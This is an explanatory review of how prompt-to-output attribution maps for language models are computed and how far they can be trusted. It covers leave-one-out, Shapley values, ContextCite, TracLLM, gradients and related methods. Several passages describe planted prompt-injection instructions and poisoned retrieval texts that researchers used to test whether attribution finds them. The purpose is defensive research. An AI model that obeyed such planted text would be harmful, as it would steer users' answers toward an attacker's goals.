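# Mapping prompts to outputs in language-model interfaces: how the maps are made and how far they can be trusted

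## What a map from prompt to output claims to show

Input attribution is a family of techniques for estimating how much each part of a language model's input contributed to a chosen part of its answer. Interfaces usually show the result as a heat map, with darker colour on higher-scoring words, or as passages highlighted when the user selects a sentence of the answer. These displays have no settled name. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls them highlight explanations, while other researchers use saliency, feature attribution or context attribution to mean much the same thing. Some interfaces use the same kind of highlighting for a different purpose, to show the passages that support the answer.

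### Where "golf" comes from

Captum is an open-source library for explaining machine-learning models. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried it on the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer ...". They studied the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Golf isn't mentioned in the prompt, so which of the prompt's words made the model likely to write it?

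A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is all the text it receives before it answers: instructions, documents, examples and the question. Here the context is only the two lines about Dave. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. When the model gets to "golf", its input already contains "playing". The part of the answer that the model has already written is called the generated prefix. It complicates everything that follows because, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out, each generated token is both an output and an input.

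If x stands for the context and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so most methods use the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives "playing" a probability of 0.3 and then gives "golf" a probability of 0.4 after it, the two words together have a probability of 0.12. Their log-probabilities, −1.20 and −0.92, add up to −2.12. Miglani and colleagues set out to explain a sum of this kind.

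That sum can be computed even for an answer the model didn't write. The online tutorial for Captum runs the same prompt on a chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. The model continued with "travel, golf, and hiking", but the tutorial computes scores for "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Strictly, then, the scores show how the prompt made a given text more or less likely, which is close to explaining why the model wrote it but not quite the same.

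To get the scores, Miglani and colleagues cut the prompt into five pieces, replaced the pieces with alternatives in many different combinations, and averaged the difference that each piece made. The result is an attribution score for every pair of prompt piece and activity:

| Piece of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.4660 | −0.2640 | −0.4515 |
| Palm Coast | 1.0810 | −0.8762 | −0.2699 |
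| FL | 0.6070 | −0.3620 | −0.3513 |
| lawyer | 0.7584 | −0.1966 | 0.0331 |
| His | 0.2217 | −0.0650 | −0.2577 |

"Palm Coast" raised the probability of golf the most, ahead of "lawyer". On a natural-log scale, a score of 1.08 means the probability was multiplied by about 2.9, and the −0.88 for hiking means it was cut by more than half. The man's name and pronoun made golfing more likely and cooking less likely, an association that the paper flags as potentially biased.

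These numbers depend on two choices, the comparison and the unit of text. A score for "Palm Coast" measures the difference between Palm Coast and whatever replaced it, so the score may change if a different city is used. The Captum tutorial therefore says that the city favours golf and disfavours hiking "compared with" Seattle. The unit matters because Llama 2 splits "Palm" into two tokens, "Pal" and "m", and a separate score for each would mean very little. Even the whole word is a poor unit, since replacing "Palm" alone leaves the name of a town that probably does not exist, and the model's reaction to a nonsense town is weak evidence of its reaction to a real one. Many tools therefore score spans, which are continuous stretches of text of any length from one token to several paragraphs.

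Ablation means removing or blanking part of the input to see how the output changes. It can miss causes when parts are removed one at a time. The tutorial describes a model that predicts golf if a person is a lawyer *or* lives in Palm Coast. When the prompt includes both facts, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. Removing both makes the probability of golf drop sharply. A map built from single removals would therefore leave both "lawyer" and "Palm Coast" blank, although together they account for the whole prediction.

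### Causing an answer and supporting it

Suppose an interface colours "Palm Coast" dark when the user clicks on "golf". The table supports the highlight if the colour means that those words helped cause the output. But the highlight is misleading if the user takes it to mean that the prompt gives reason to believe Dave plays golf, since many people in Palm Coast don't play.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two claims in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Contributive attribution is the claim that a source helped cause the output. Corroborative attribution is the claim that a source supports what the output says, whether or not the model used it. Worledge and colleagues found that researchers in two separate fields used the word "attribution" for these claims, mostly without referring to each other's work.

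The two claims need very different tests. To test corroboration, one checks whether the source contains the same words as the output or a fair paraphrase, or whether the output follows logically from the source. The result does not depend on which model wrote the output. Contribution always concerns a particular model and a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, asking whether a model trained without a given document would have produced the same output. In an appendix, they ask what the output would have been if the source had not been in the context, which is the version of the question that matters for prompts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) then built a method around that second question in *ContextCite*.

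They also describe how a passage can cause an answer without supporting it, as when a model misinterprets a fact in its context and writes something false. Suppose a news article reports that a bridge closed in 2019, and the model answers that the bridge opened in 2019. A search for supporting passages may find nothing, because the article doesn't support that answer. A contributive method should identify the sentence about the closure, and a person who reads it can quickly see that the model mistook the closing for an opening.

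*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the reverse case. A user asks about pandas, a Python library for handling data, and the context includes documentation stating that the command df.append() works in version 1.x. The model answers correctly, and the passage plainly supports the answer. But the model may also have in-weight knowledge of this fact, meaning that it learned the fact in training and can state it without the context. Deleting the passage may then barely change the answer, so the passage gets a score near zero. As in the golf-or-lawyer problem, there are two sufficient causes, here the passage and the model's training.

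Trinh and colleagues argue that asking whether a passage contributed to an output can mean asking about its text or about the knowledge it carries, and that removal-based methods address only the text. A low score may mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model also had its information from another source, and the score alone does not show which. This ambiguity matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search step places documents in the context and the model answers from them. Those documents often repeat things that a large model has already learned.

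A numbered link after a sentence indicates that the linked page supports the sentence. It does not establish that the model took the sentence from that page, though readers may well assume so. In post-rationalisation, a model writes an answer first and then attaches a citation that fits. The cited page can fully support the answer even though the answer did not come from it.

### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

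A contributive map can also look sensible while being wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Earlier work often treated the two as the same. In the Captum experiment, the city scored higher than "lawyer" for "golf", but a map that coloured "lawyer" darkest would strike many people as right, since lawyers who golf are a familiar stereotype.

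They worry about people who act on explanations. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than one that looks odd and puts the judge on guard.

A map can help people make better decisions even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system produces heat maps by highlighting random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking maps, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun treats this kind of benefit as a third quality, utility, which researchers have to measure separately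 from the other two.

People cannot judge whether a map is faithful just by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model reached its answer. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to work on the model, for instance by erasing the supposedly important words and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out and so will fail on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A purely corroborative highlight does not need these tests, because it is not meant to show how the model works and can be checked using the texts alone.

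### From pictures to generated text

The heat maps come from work on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and asked which pixels most influenced the score for a class, such as a breed of dog. They used one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and drew the pixels with large gradients as bright. They then used these saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of the images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had been trained on where the objects were. That is impressive for a network without such training. But the competition tests whether the map highlights the place where a person would look, so a faithful map of a network that recognised boats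 by the water around them would score badly.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to text, with words in place of pixels. For "I hate the movie", all three networks they tested put the most weight on "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's map gave weight only to the second clause, even though the network rated the sentence very negative. The same network confidently rated the second clause positive on its own, so the first clause must have driven the negative rating, and the map missed it. They suggest that a gradient may be too rough an approximation for a highly non-linear model.

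They also tried networks that generate text. When a network had to reproduce a sentence word by word, each word at first depended mainly on the matching word in the input. As the output grew, the words already produced mattered more and the input mattered less. By the time the network produced "boring", that word depended more on the "plot" and "is" it had already produced than on "boring" in the input.

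Over the next few years, most research on attribution for generated text dealt with machine translation. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, explains that a classifier needs only one score per input token, while generated text needs a table of scores for each input token's effect on each output token. The inputs also grow to include each word the model has already written. In one example, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and rendered "her" as *zijn*, "his". For that word, the English "teacher" scored only 0.03, while the model's own earlier choice of *leraar*, a male teacher, scored 0.13. A map that showed only the English sentence would have left out a likely source of the mistake.

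Mapping a prompt to an output is one of several ways to trace what a model writes. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model whose output can be traced to input tokens, internal concepts and training data. Tracing to training data looks for the origin of an output in the text the model learned from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) do this in *OLMoTrace* by finding word-for-word matches, which they warn readers not to treat as causes or supporting evidence. Research on internal circuits studies what happens between prompt and output. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, approximates a model with a more interpretable replacement and draws a graph of the steps in its computation.

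### Developers and readers

The maps have two main audiences, who need different things from them. Developers want to know why a prompt produces bad output. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for recommending dishes from a menu. A diner likes cheese and cannot eat eggs, but the model's output describes the Quiche Lorraine as "worth trying". The developer selects that sentence, and the heat map darkens a line in one of the prompt's worked examples. That line notes that a soup contains onions, which the diner in the example dislikes, yet the next line reads "You have to try it", apparently a copy-and-paste slip. The developer corrects the example and runs the prompt again.

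The darkest line in that story was only near the faulty one, which the developer then found by reading. Tenney and colleagues concede that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and recommend them as heuristics. A heuristic can be good enough for a developer, because a wrong hint wastes a few minutes and the next run of the prompt exposes it.

Readers who check answers are in a weaker position, since they seldom delete a paragraph and run the model again to see whether a highlight was right. Someone who has asked a model to summarise news articles wants to know whether the summary is accurate and whether anything in it is made up, and for that they mainly need a passage to compare with each claim. If the passage doesn't support the claim, it helps to know what caused the model to make it. The cause may be a misread sentence or, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues show, text that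 an attacker planted in the context to steer the answer. Some professional users need both supporting passages and causes. Worledge and colleagues give the example of legal drafting, where a lawyer has to confirm that a generated document complies with local law and also has to know which earlier documents its concepts came from, because a small change of wording can matter in a legal text.

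## Maps made by altering the prompt and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out whether a passage affected an answer is to remove it and run the model again. Methods that do this can work without access to the model's internals, because they only alter the prompt and measure how the probability of the answer changes. Most of the computation goes into running the model, since each altered prompt needs another run and a long document has hundreds of sentences to test. The results also depend on how many pieces a method removes at once, and changing that number alone can move a passage from the bottom of the map's ranking to the top.

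### Removing one piece at a time

Leave-one-out, the simplest of these methods, splits the context into n sources, usually sentences or paragraphs, and removes each in turn. If C is the full context, Q the question and R the answer the model originally gave, the score of source sᵢ is the drop in the log-probability of that answer:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

The software recalculates the log-probability of the original answer with each source removed, without having the model write a new one. For n sources, this takes n + 1 runs, one with everything in place and one for each missing source (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). SelfCite, a method for training models to cite their sources, uses removal effects of this kind as a reward.

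Suppose a visitor asks when a museum opened, and the context has three sentences. Sentence A gives the year as 1931, sentence B gives the same year in other words, and sentence C is about the café. The model answers "1931" with probability 0.9 if A or B is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing any one sentence leaves A or B in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the map gives all three sentences a score of zero, although the answer depends almost entirely on A and B.

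The golf-or-lawyer problem is common in search results, because several pages often report the same fact. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying case. A user asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One passage in the context gives the date, and another is an attacker's instruction to output that same date. Either is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out may give the attacker's text a score near zero.

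A blank map can also cause errors in a program that uses the scores. Trinh and colleagues describe a rule that attributes a source's content to in-weight knowledge if the source's share of the positive leave-one-out scores is below average. When no score is positive, the rule attributes everything to in-weight knowledge. In the museum example, it would attribute the answer to the model's training, even though the answer came from the page.

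### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, the method starts with an empty context and adds the sources one by one in a random order, noting how much each raises the probability of the answer. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(sᵢ) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with sᵢ) − v(S) ]

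The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the sources in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the sources in which exactly those in S come before sᵢ.

Three sentences can be added in six orders. In each order, whichever of A and B comes first raises the probability by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. A comes before B in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4. B also gets 0.4, and C gets zero. The values always add up to the difference between the full context and an empty one, here 0.8, so repeating a fact lowers the value of each sentence that states it. If five sentences gave the year, each would get 0.16.

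The scores hide something else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Here neither sentence is enough alone. If the answer has probability 0.9 with both sentences and 0.1 otherwise, whichever comes second gets the credit, and each again averages 0.4. The scores for each of the two sentences under three methods are as follows, with the linear fit explained below:

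| Method | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (drop in probability) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear fit (logit scale) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A Shapley map looks the same whether two passages repeat each other or depend on each other. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth running on the few passages that a Shapley map picks out.

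Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the sources, which means more than a trillion runs for 40 sentences. In practice researchers sample a few random orders of the sources, which takes about one run per source for each order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which describes a system for trimming contexts, reports that leave-one-out scores are reasonable when compute is limited but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

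### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to get useful scores from far fewer runs. Instead of working through the sources in order, it removes about half of them at random, many times over, and then looks for a simple formula that predicts the results:

1. Keep or drop each source with equal probability, and delete the dropped ones from the context.
2. Run the model on what is left and record p, the probability of the original answer.
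3. Convert p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities are stuck between 0 and 1, while logits can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
4. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times, and fit a formula that predicts the logit by adding up one weight for each source that was present. The weights are the attribution scores.

With 98 sentences and 32 trials, ordinary regression would have many equally good solutions, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sources matter. To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages and counted how many changed the probability of a statement at least twofold. Usually only a few did, even in long contexts. In theory, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of sources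 that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

One of their examples is a text of 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica. Two of the sentences account for most of the answer, and the results of the random trials fall into four clusters, according to which of the two were present. The effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each, so a linear formula fits well.

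It fits the museum example less well. An unpenalised fit to all eight subsets of A, B and C gives A and B weights of about 2.2 each and C a weight of zero, with a starting value of −1.1. With all three sentences present, the formula predicts a logit of 3.3 (a probability of 0.96), but the true value is 2.2 (0.9). With only one of A and B present, it predicts a probability of 0.75, but the true value is again 0.9. Once either A or B is present, adding the other changes nothing, and a sum of fixed weights cannot represent that. Even so, the fit gives A and B much larger weights than C, which leave-one-out does not.

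Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random trials and checking whether the scores predict their results, a sensible precaution that requires only a few extra runs.

The ContextCite paper tested its method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles, Hotpot QA needs facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail consists of news articles to summarise. The paper measured how far the answer's probability fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. It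 also performed best in a smaller test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Both measures are deletion tests, which favour a method built on deletions. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal matters most, since leave-one-out measures that directly.

The longer the context, the more compute this method saves over leave-one-out. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA average 166 sentences, so 32 trials take about a fifth of the compute. The news articles average about 32 sentences, so the two methods take nearly the same amount. Attributing an answer still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, but the trials can run in parallel, and once they are done, explaining any other sentence of the same answer takes little more.

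Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in documents to see if ContextCite would find them. In one set of tests, 91 attacks on Llama 3 succeeded, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. ContextCite appeared to miss a string of characters that the team had inserted into a Wikipedia article on Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise the article even without the planted string.

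Scores for individual words were less reliable, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do. When a model answered that a football team's third quarter was scoreless, the word "scoreless" in the phrase about the third quarter received a score of 14.1. The same word in a phrase about the first quarter received 7.1, although that phrase is not about the third quarter.

### Fewer runs and cheaper ones

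Liu and colleagues kept leave-one-out as their target but looked for ways to estimate it with less computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't change what it computed for the text before it. Their method, AttriBoT, stores and reuses those results, which halves the work in theory and made it about 1.6 times faster in practice. It can also remove whole paragraphs first, then examine sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. With ten paragraphs, it might keep the top two and score only their sentences, in a context cut down to those two paragraphs. Using a smaller model from the same family to estimate the scores reduces computation the most. On Hotpot QA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.

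Together these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Attribution then took a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer, which would make it practical to attach a map to every response. But a smaller stand-in model shows its own reaction to the missing text, which may differ from the large model's. If only the large model learned a fact in training, the small one may depend on a passage that the large one could do without. Liu and colleagues report that their shortcuts agreed better with human annotations of the important passages than with the large model's own scores. The approximation therefore seems to work best for passages a person would expect to matter, and it may miss the large model's peculiarities.

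AttriBoT was also as accurate as ContextCite with far less computation, but accuracy here means agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate. By this measure, a blank map would be a perfect result for the museum example.

TracLLM is meant to find which passages in a long context caused a bad answer, such as the Reddit joke that led Google's AI search to suggest adding glue to pizza. The user chooses how many passages, K, to look for. TracLLM divides the context into a few large groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each of those in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K set to 5, this takes six rounds and about 60 runs for each random order of the groups, compared with 200 runs for ordinary Shapley sampling.

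TracLLM also averages only the largest Shapley contributions, for example the top 20%. An average over all orders understates the role of "Bob is taller than Charlie", which helps only if the sentence about Alice is already there. In the museum example, A and B would each get 0.8 under TracLLM's method, because repetition no longer dilutes the scores. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are better for ranking passages than for dividing credit.

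Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley scores finds every responsible passage when any one of them is enough for the answer, or when all of them are needed. The proof assumes that K is at least the number of responsible passages and that the answer depends on nothing else in the context.

Their experiments resemble the museum example because they planted the same malicious instruction five times in each document. In a second set, they added five false texts to a retrieval system's database, most of which could produce the wrong answer alone. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the MuSiQue and Natural Questions datasets. Precision is the share of the passages a method picked out that were malicious.

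| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | False texts: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |

Leave-one-out fails badly, as the theory predicts. The method in the last row does surprisingly well. It gives the model one passage at a time, with nothing else in the context, and measures how likely the answer is. On the planted instructions, it is just as precise as TracLLM and about a hundred times faster. It should do poorly on the puzzle about Alice, where neither sentence is enough alone, but few of these attacks were like that. For a first look at a suspected attack, the faster method seems the better choice.

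In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) study how few runs are needed to estimate leave-one-out scores. They assign every token a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). They then vary many of these numbers at once in random directions, use the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of removing each token, and directly measure that effect for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. The number of runs needed to get every score to within an error of about ε grows as √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 215 times an unstated constant, so the method saves runs only on very long prompts. They also prove that no method limited to the same kind of queries can do better.

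The guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that the complicated joint effects of many tokens are small. Liaw and colleagues found signs of it in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one and needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services don't have. The method still estimates leave-one-out scores, so duplicates would still score zero.

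### Phrases, sentences and sets of words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a method that scores sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into smaller pieces and scores those. Sentence scores alone may be too coarse if only one phrase mattered, but scoring every phrase in a document takes many more runs. For example, the question might be "Where was Beyoncé born?" and the context might have one sentence about her career and another about her childhood. MExGen gives the childhood sentence a high score, then splits it into pieces such as "Born", "raised" and "in Houston" and scores each one.

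An article with 40 sentences of six phrases each has 240 phrases, so scoring every phrase with leave-one-out would take about 240 runs. If MExGen scores the 40 sentences first and splits only the top ten, it then has 60 phrases and 30 unsplit sentences to score, for a total of about 130 runs. MExGen can also use versions of Shapley values and of ContextCite's linear fit that remove at most two or three pieces at a time. The linear version needs about five to ten runs per piece. For larger models, however, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used plain leave-one-out at the sentence stage to save money. Two sentences that repeat each other may then both score near zero, and MExGen may never split either into phrases.

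MExGen also works with models that return text but no probabilities. The model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and MExGen measures how similar that answer is to the original one. One of its measures, BERTScore, uses a separate language model to compare the meanings of the words in the two answers.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and dataset, removing up to a fifth of the text in order of the scores each method gave it. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing tool based on Shapley values, in seven of them. Leave-one-out was nearly as good as the more elaborate versions every time, which suggests that duplicates are a smaller problem in ordinary news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs than in TracLLM's attacks. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to rank the parts of an article by their importance to its own summary.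 Its rankings were less accurate than MExGen's best scores, though the difference was small on one of the two news datasets.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then showed heat maps of news articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. The participants compared maps based on BERTScore with maps based on log-probability and judged which better explained how the model had written its summary. BERTScore won by 57% to 35%, and 64% preferred it overall. Participants also rated the linear version above the Shapley version, although the two had performed almost equally in the deletion tests. Since participants could see only the article, the summary and the colours, their answers are evidence of plausibility. The researchers say that the study measured perception and not necessarily fidelity. When deletion tests measured the drop in log-probability, the log-probability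 maps did best.

Sometimes the words that matter are scattered and work as a group. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the example "Write a story about a doctor and his patient" in their paper on *XPrompt*, a method they later renamed JoPA. Removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because the remaining word suggests the missing one. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time, therefore gives the highest score to "his".

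JoPA searches for the k tokens whose joint removal makes the original answer least likely. It calculates a gradient once to get a first guess. Then it repeatedly swaps one token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps each swap that makes the answer less likely. Each attempted swap requires one run of the model.

JoPA outputs a set of words without showing how much each contributed, and the user has to choose the set's size, k. With k set to 2, the best pair in the museum example is A and B, which is correct. But if the answer depends on both sentences, as in the puzzle about Alice, removing either one is enough to make the answer wrong. Removing one of them along with an irrelevant sentence then changes the answer as much as removing both, so the two pairs tie and JoPA may return the wrong one.

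The table below compares the methods for a context of n pieces. Its last column refers to the museum example, where either of two sentences is enough.

| Method | Model runs needed | Finds both sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | No |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | Yes |
| Sampled Shapley values | About n per random order | Yes |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in its tests | Yes |
| AttriBoT | About n + 1 or fewer, many on shorter text or a smaller model | No |
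| TracLLM with Shapley | About K × log n per random order | Yes |
| MExGen | About 1 to 10 per piece scored | Only if it removes pairs |
| JoPA | One gradient and one run per swap | Yes, if k is 2 |
| Liaw and colleagues | Does not grow with n | No |

### Altering the prompt without deleting text

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the ones around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. A drop in the answer's probability could come from the missing fact about Charlie or from the new claim about John.

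Deletion can also leave a prompt unlike anything the model was trained on, as with the nonsense town in the Palm Coast example. ContextCite limits the problem by removing whole sentences, and MExGen by removing only a few pieces at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having another language model fill the gaps with words that fit, but this brought no measurable improvement.

AtMan, which researchers at the German company Aleph Alpha introduced in 2023, leaves the text unchanged. As a language model processes each token, a mechanism called attention determines how much information it takes from each earlier token. AtMan reduces the attention paid to one token throughout the network and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. If a prompt mentions a French guest and the model recommends cheese, AtMan would suppress "French" and check whether "cheese" becomes less likely.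 Like leave-one-out, it needs about one run per token, but it can also suppress tokens with similar meanings together, which should help with duplicates. Aleph Alpha offered these explanations to customers of its language models, an early use of such maps in a commercial product.

AtMan keeps the sentence grammatical and every word in place, but it may still put the model in an internal state that no normal prompt would produce. The problem of unfamiliar input may therefore persist inside the network. Liaw and colleagues similarly weaken parts of the context by gradually masking attention. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to do this, and that some ways would break the stability their method relies on.

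Noiser, a method from 2025, adds random noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It then measures how stable the model's prediction remains. Limiting the noise keeps the altered embedding fairly close to the original, and so closer to the inputs the model was trained on. But the model may still process the altered embedding as the same word. The score therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to a disturbance, which may differ from the effect of removing the word.

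Guide Labs instead trained its model, Steerling-8B (2026), to handle a learned "blank" token that can stand in for any word. Because of this training, a drop in probability when a word is blanked out is less likely to result from the text being unusual. The method works only for models trained this way, so it cannot help explain the ones most people use. Training with blanks may also make a model better at inferring the hidden word. In a story about a doctor and his blank, "patient" is easy to infer, so hiding it may change the output little and its score could again be too low.

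## Maps read from gradients and attention

Rerunning a model with each sentence removed in turn is slow. Anyone with access to the model's internals can use gradients or attention weights instead. Gradients measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, and they need only one extra pass through the network. Attention weights, which the model computes anyway, record how much each token drew on each earlier one. Either can colour a whole prompt quickly, but neither measures what happens when a passage is removed, and both can miss a real cause.

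### What a gradient measures

No token lies partway between "lawyer" and "judge", so the software can't change a word slightly as it can a pixel's brightness. For text, it instead computes the gradient with respect to the numbers in each token's embedding. This gives a slope for every number, often thousands per token, but a heat map requires a single score for each token.

The gradient norm adds up the sizes of the slopes, ignoring their signs. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, with slopes of 0.3 and 0.5. The gradient norm is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, but gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A gradient-norm map would colour the token dark, and a gradient-times-input map would leave it almost blank. They differ because the norm measures how sensitive the output is to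 any change in the embedding, while the product estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

That estimate is exact for a linear model, where analysts have long multiplied each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Language models are far from linear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a network that has one input:

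f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

In a model with a single input, x, the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Something similar can happen when a prompt contains redundant evidence. In the museum example, where sentences A and B both give the opening year, slightly weakening A may not change the output while B is present. A gradient map could then leave both sentences blank, just as leave-one-out does.

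### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy is to measure the slope all the way from a neutral starting point, the baseline, to the actual input. If F is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline, the score of the i-th input number is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the first factor is the distance from the baseline to the real value. In the one-input network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

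The software averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so integrated gradients can easily require more computation than ContextCite with 32 trials. But the number of points doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens, so the method can score every token of a long prompt at once.

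The choice of baseline affects the scores, just as the Captum scores for "Palm Coast" depended on the city that replaced it. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input. No word has an all-zero embedding, and most points between it and a real word's embedding don't correspond to words either. The score therefore averages the model's responses to inputs that never appeared in training, a problem that deleting words also has.

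The method's best-known property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the probability of "golf" is 0.4 with the prompt about Dave and 0.01 with the baseline, the scores should add up to 0.39. A developer can check the sum and use more points if it is off, though Nguyen found that on one type of language model it can still be far off. Completeness guarantees only the total, so a useless method that gave the whole total to the first word of every prompt would also satisfy it.

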